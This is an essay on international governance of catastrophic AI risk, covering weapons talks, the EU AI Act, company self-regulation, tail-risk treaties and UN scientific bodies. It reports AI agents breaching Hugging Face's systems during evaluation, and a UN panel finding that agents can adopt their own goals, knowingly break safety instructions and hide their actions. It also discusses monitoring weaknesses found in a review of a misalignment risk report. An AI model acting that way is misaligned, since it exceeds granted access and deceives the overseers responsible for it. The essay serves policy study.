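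News reports described the result differently. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, describes a pledge to develop new rules within two years, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stresses the lack of any firm commitment. Both descriptions are fair. States now have a task and a date, which is more than Rhodes and Kemp expected, but any member can still block a binding result in 2028. Their diagnosis that the great powers are uninterested also needs updating, since those powers cared enough about these weapons to spend a week arguing over a verb.

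Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, and both treaties went further than the convention had. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably be strict, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

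**Cyberwarfare.** States have made more progress on cybercrime than on cyberwarfare. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires its parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems and to share electronic evidence. Like the Budapest Convention, a European treaty from 2001, it covers how states pursue criminals, but not what a state's own military or intelligence services may do to another country's power grid.

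The main guidance on this is still the eleven norms of 2015, together with existing international law. Governments have repeatedly agreed that the UN Charter, including its ban on the use of force, applies to cyberspace. In July 2025 they agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups on the subject with a permanent UN forum. Russia has called for a new treaty, while Western governments have mostly preferred to apply existing law.

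Rhodes and Kemp overstated the gap in 2019, but much of it remains. No dedicated treaty limits cyberattacks by states, and nobody can enforce the voluntary norms. The norms do not mention AI, but a norm against damaging a hospital's computers applies whether a person or an AI system writes the malicious code. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, which puts more strain on rules that are already hard to enforce because attackers can hide who they are.

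The greatest change since 2019 is in the law on advanced AI, and most of it comes from the European Union. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Suppliers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

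These rules do not depend on whether a model is as capable as a human, which avoids an argument about when HLMI has arrived. They also address catastrophe fairly directly. The Act's preamble mentions models that make weapons easier to acquire, models that copy themselves and failures of alignment with human intent. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, under which they assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

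The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does almost nothing about autonomous weapons or cyberwarfare. It also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that kept its most capable model for internal research might owe few duties under the Act, although a misaligned model could do harm inside the company too.

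The Council of Europe's convention is an international treaty open to countries outside Europe, and its signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks AI systems pose to these and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. They can choose how to apply the convention to private companies and need not apply it to national security activities. A government could use its risk assessments to look for catastrophic dangers, but the convention has no specific provision for this.

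Britain's proposal is closer to what Rhodes and Kemp had in mind with HLMI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is only an agenda for now. If it becomes a G20 statement, it would be like the G20's statements on climate change, which Rhodes and Kemp write are not binding but can help to shape norms and build political momentum.

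HLMI therefore now has some governance, but still no worldwide treaty of its own. Chinese companies have become major developers since 2017, when Baum reasonably hoped that having nearly all AGI projects in the United States or allied countries might make policy simpler. A law that applies to companies through their presence in the European market has little power over those that can do without that market.

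### Company self-regulation

Kemp and Rhodes list "the legitimacy and potential dangers of self-regulation" among the issues requiring attention, but do not develop the point. One danger is that a company judging its own safety has a financial reason to be lenient. Legitimacy is a separate problem, because even an honest company has no obvious right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

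A review from 2026 shows how far voluntary scrutiny can go. Anthropic had published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

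Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outside group see unpublished material and publish such a critical review, which is more than self-regulation usually involved in 2019. But examples withheld from the public version worried METR and led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone relying on the published report alone would have been too optimistic.

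METR's reason for agreeing is not very reassuring either. It relies on the models' limited capability, a safety margin that shrinks with every better model, and Anthropic's business is making better models. METR can publish its doubts but cannot delay a release. The EU's rules help somewhat because a regulator oversees part of this process and the code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases. But the regulator still depends heavily on what companies measure and report about their own models.

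### What the three dangers leave out

The EU's code covers four risks. Two of them, cyberattacks and loss of control, match dangers that Rhodes and Kemp chose. The other two, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, are missing from the map's section on AI. Rhodes and Kemp also chose autonomous weapons, which the code leaves out because of the Act's military exemption.

Of these, the biological risk is the more serious omission. An AI system could help someone with little training to make a dangerous pathogen, or help an expert to design a worse one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make biological weapons. The map's category of "misused HLMI" would cover this kind of misuse if the chatbot were capable enough, but it would not cover some AI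 tools for biology that do only one job, such as designing proteins. These tools cannot hold a conversation or write a contract, so they are nowhere near HLMI by the map's definition, but they could still make a pandemic worse.

AI may also affect the risk of nuclear war without launching any weapons. A warning system could classify a harmless launch as an attack, or advise a leader to respond before people can check the evidence. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement between only two of the nuclear-armed states, and it does not cover the software that informs the decision.

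These cases fit awkwardly into the map because it lists AI among the hazards. AI can also act more like a driver of hazards, making several others more likely or more severe. It could even contribute to a lasting world dictatorship by making surveillance cheap enough to cover everyone. A regulator who worked only from the map's three dangers would have no reason to ask a protein-design company how its software could be misused.

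## What does it suggest about coordinating the governance of AI?

If an AI protein-design tool helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, health agencies, members of the biological weapons treaty and AI regulators would all have reason to act. Each group could set up its own forum and write its own rules, but Kemp and Rhodes warn that adding institutions creates three problems. International bodies are already short of money and staff, so every new task stretches them further. Poorer states struggle to take part in so many forums, which leaves richer states with more say over the rules. And as rules multiply, more of them duplicate or contradict each other.

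Rhodes and Kemp do not measure how large these problems are. Cihon and colleagues add that organisations working separately on AI must each hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he describes UN agencies fighting over mandates as donations shrink, and lobbying governments to strengthen one agency at another's expense. This is one negotiator's view, but it suggests that these problems make each other worse, since an agency short of money has a reason to claim work that another agency already does.

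### When overlap helps and when it harms

Some overlap between agencies is useful. Influenza can pass from poultry to people, so neither a health agency nor a veterinary one can track it alone. The World Organisation for Animal Health and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run a joint network of experts on animal influenza. With WHO, they also run an early warning system for diseases that cross between animals, people and ecosystems. Each agency keeps its own mandate and legal instruments. Despite this cooperation, the 2019 health security index that Kemp and Rhodes cite found that vets, wildlife specialists and public health officials were still poorly coordinated within countries.

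Nitrogen pollution is an example of a problem that nobody is responsible for as a whole. The climate convention covers nitrous oxide, a European air pollution treaty covers nitrogen oxides and ammonia, and a water convention covers nitrates. The biodiversity convention and two regional sea commissions have their own targets. Yet all these substances can come from the same fertilised field, and a farmer who cuts one may increase another. Kemp and Rhodes think this fragmentation has hindered progress and would prefer an integrated regime aimed at the pollution's sources.

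In the ozone case, the promotion of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987 helped protect the ozone layer but harmed the climate. Cihon and colleagues use this to show the problem with having no central authority. States agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons in the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, not in 2015 as stated in both papers. The case only partly supports Cihon and colleagues' point, because many of the chemicals that hydrofluorocarbons replaced warm the climate even more. The members of the ozone treaty also fixed the problem without a central body, although it took them 29 years.

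AI most resembles nitrogen, because one general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack, a weapon or a propaganda campaign, and separate bodies deal with each. Cihon and colleagues point out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so they are the equivalent of regulating fertiliser at its source.

### The five recommendations

Rhodes and Kemp end with five suggestions:

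- Identify policies that address several risks at once.
- Study how drivers and hazards interact, including the thresholds beyond which a civilisation might fail.
- Explore "tail-risk treaties", whose obligations increase quickly when early signs of catastrophe appear.
- Examine where different areas of governance support or undermine each other, and consider a coordinating body for the whole UN system if action on one risk could worsen another.
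- Build up the UN's capacity to foresee and oversee catastrophic risks.

Most of these are calls for research. The third and fifth come closest to describing new institutions.

### How a tail-risk treaty for AI might work

States usually have to negotiate again before they take on stricter duties under an ordinary treaty, but under a tail-risk treaty they would agree on those duties while the emergency was still hypothetical. Kemp and Rhodes had mainly environmental risks in mind and did not draft such a treaty. A version for AI would need a warning sign, a judge to decide whether it had appeared, and a duty that followed automatically.

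*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding early warning signs of an event such as the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a note at the start of Rhodes and Kemp's chapter recommends it for this purpose. Experts list the milestones on the way to the event, then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone is a "canary" if it has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck on the way to something important. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

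Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on HLMI. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, and they describe the result as far from definitive. Its three canaries are flexible memory, the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and reuse, and the ability to reason about things it cannot observe directly, such as intentions.

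None of these canaries would work as a legal trigger, because there is no agreed test for "flexible memory", for example. AI systems now do advanced mathematics, which the graph places after the first canary, yet nobody can say when that canary appeared. A treaty would need a trigger that is easier to verify, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside computer system without permission.

This happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that all three came together in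 a real system. That makes the incident a very clear sign for the drafters of a treaty.

The UN General Assembly established this panel of 40 experts in 2025, and it would be an obvious candidate for a treaty's judge. Its brief on the breach offers two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Poor cybersecurity calls for repairs at particular companies, while a flaw in training methods might justify stopping some kinds of training everywhere. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. That is a sensible position for scientists, but a treaty's judge would have to give a yes-or-no answer.

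Once the judge confirmed the sign, states might have a duty to admit inspectors, share their data on similar incidents or pause the training of the largest models. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of a possible biological risk. But Anthropic set its own threshold, judged its own model and bore the burden itself. Under a treaty, a government could lose a valuable lead because another country's laboratory had an accident.

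The government that found the sign first would also have a reason to hide it, as governments do with disease outbreaks. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa. A treaty would have to protect whoever reported the sign, perhaps by imposing the same duties on everyone and punishing only concealment.

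False alarms are another difficulty. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather overspend on monitoring than miss a major change. That is good advice for monitoring, but an automatic pause would be far more disruptive, and states might leave the treaty after two or three mistaken ones. It would be better if a weak sign led only to inspections and a pause required much stronger evidence.

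The method also assumes that some time passes between a milestone and its consequences. If AI progresses faster than the judge can investigate, the duty will start too late. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge the further risk that a good map of milestones would show developers what to work on next.

### Foresight at the UN

In 2019 the UN had little capacity to look ahead. The board of its agency heads was considering how to use foresight in its work, and a proposal for an ombudsman for future generations had failed in 2012. Kemp and Rhodes wanted a way to combine the foresight exercises that national governments run, so that analysts could compare them across countries and over time.

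The UN has since done more. In 2021 the secretary-general proposed a regular report on global risks, a "Futures Lab" to spread foresight methods, and an emergency platform, a set procedure for bringing governments, agencies and companies together in a major crisis. The first Global Risk Report came out in July 2025. But governments did not adopt the emergency platform in the Pact for the Future of September 2024. They only asked the secretary-general to consider ways to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks".

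Governments have been more willing to let the UN study catastrophes than to let it prepare to manage them. Allowing the study meets part of the fifth recommendation, but a tail-risk treaty would need the other part, the preparation they resisted, because its purpose is to agree on the response before a crisis.

### One AI body or many?

Kemp and Rhodes leave open whether AI should have one international body or many, and whether states could deal with its dangers together, for instance through a body for military AI. Kemp took up the question of one body or many in a separate 2020 paper with Cihon and Maas, which weighs six considerations.

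| Consideration | Favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) made common trade rules stick and influenced other areas of law |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements burden states with meetings and reports |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
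| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property talks from one UN body to another and then to the WTO |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

The WTO is Kemp and Rhodes's best example of what a central body can do, but environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Kemp and Rhodes give trade restrictions much of the credit for saving the ozone layer, so a strong trade body may have discouraged the negotiators of other treaties from using one of the few tools known to work. A powerful AI body could likewise discourage health or arms control agencies from writing rules they need.

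Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks to show how slow negotiations can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The number of countries is only part of the reason, since the later round also covered services, farming and intellectual property.

They use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may be hard to change and easy to capture, because lobbyists have a single target. They add that a scattered system collapses only if all its parts fail at once. This is true if several bodies do the same job, but if each covers a different danger, one failure leaves a danger uncovered.

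Breadth of membership conflicts with depth of commitment because strict rules drive states away. To include both China and the United States, a central body may have to demand little of either. With several smaller agreements, a state could accept one, such as an agreement on testing standards for autonomous weapons, and refuse the rest.

That freedom also allows forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it what it wants. The United States has led most of the successful cases. Weaker states and campaigners can do it too, as they did with the landmine ban.

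Cihon and colleagues conclude that a powerful, adaptable central body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might achieve little and still block something better. They suggest safeguards such as sunset clauses, regular renegotiation and a structure that states can extend in stages. This conclusion does not settle much, since good design is better than bad design under any arrangement. Its useful part is that a failed central body would be harder to replace than one failed body among many.

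### Watching two scientific bodies

Kemp and Rhodes expected fragmentation to continue for some time and proposed monitoring it by asking whether institutions contradict each other (conflict), take steps to complement each other (coordination), or fill gaps in governance without anyone directing them (catalyst). Researchers could survey officials, map the links between organisations and use software to compare the organisations' documents.

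The two main international assessments of AI make a good test. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit and focuses on the safety of advanced AI. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, from farming and education to security. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

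There is little sign so far of conflict between the UN panel and the Safety Report. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It adds that waiting for clear evidence of a danger may leave it too late to act, and the 2025 Safety Report described much the same dilemma. But Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

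Having the same person in both posts makes coordination easier, though this depends on that person staying. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) had proposed a deliberate division of labour, in which the UN would run a broad process involving its member states and an independent group would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. The present arrangement looks similar, but the division is already blurred, because the UN panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, which is one of those risks.

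The panel also has to coordinate with the rest of the UN. Oweke reports that governments did not want to give the UN's own technology office the job of supporting the panel, so they turned to a working group of many agencies. This keeps any one agency from taking over, but it brings competing agencies into the same secretariat.

As a catalyst, the panel has filled one gap by giving governments a shared scientific body that can respond to an incident within months, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports. Its independence is disputed. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, objects that the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements and relied heavily on evidence from developers,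 even though the panel had warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. Neither body can make rules, so governments still have to fill the gaps in law.

### Structure or political will?

Cihon and colleagues object to their own question on the grounds that the obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case reorganising institutions will not remove it. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund may be powerful because the United States backed them, not because they are centralised. The resistance of leading military powers to binding rules on autonomous weapons fits this explanation. Geopolitics obstructed even a proposal for a purely scientific body. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7, and the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

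Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, offer some evidence on how far this objection holds. From late 2019 through 2020, they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were officials in the British government, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society. The researchers found participants through trusted contacts and their referrals, then looked for themes across the transcripts.

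Scepticism was widespread among participants, who thought existing arrangements inadequate. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. Many blamed competition between states, or budgets and elections that reward short-term thinking, but when pressed, they were reluctant to explain everything by power. One said that lawmakers are like "single parents with three jobs", with no time to think beyond the next task. Another described persuading a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk, although the member of Congress the aide worked for did not much care about the issue.

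Nathan and Hyams therefore distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Some risks drop off the agenda almost by accident, and new institutions or better-chosen language can put them back. Other risks persist because powerful states or companies benefit from the way things are. The participants suggested no remedy within government for these, but several had more hope for codes of conduct, research funders and investors.

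This supports about half of the objection. Sixteen people cannot represent all policymakers, as the researchers acknowledge, and not all of the sixteen worked directly on catastrophic risk. People who spend their careers inside institutions may also overrate what one well-placed official can do. Still, the obstacle in the congressional story was inattention, and a body with a duty to raise neglected risks could help with that.

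Inattention is less of an obstacle to governing AI now than it was in 2020. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach reached New York as world leaders gathered there. Governments know about the danger, so economic and military competition, the obstacle for which the participants had no answer, probably accounts for more of what still holds them back.
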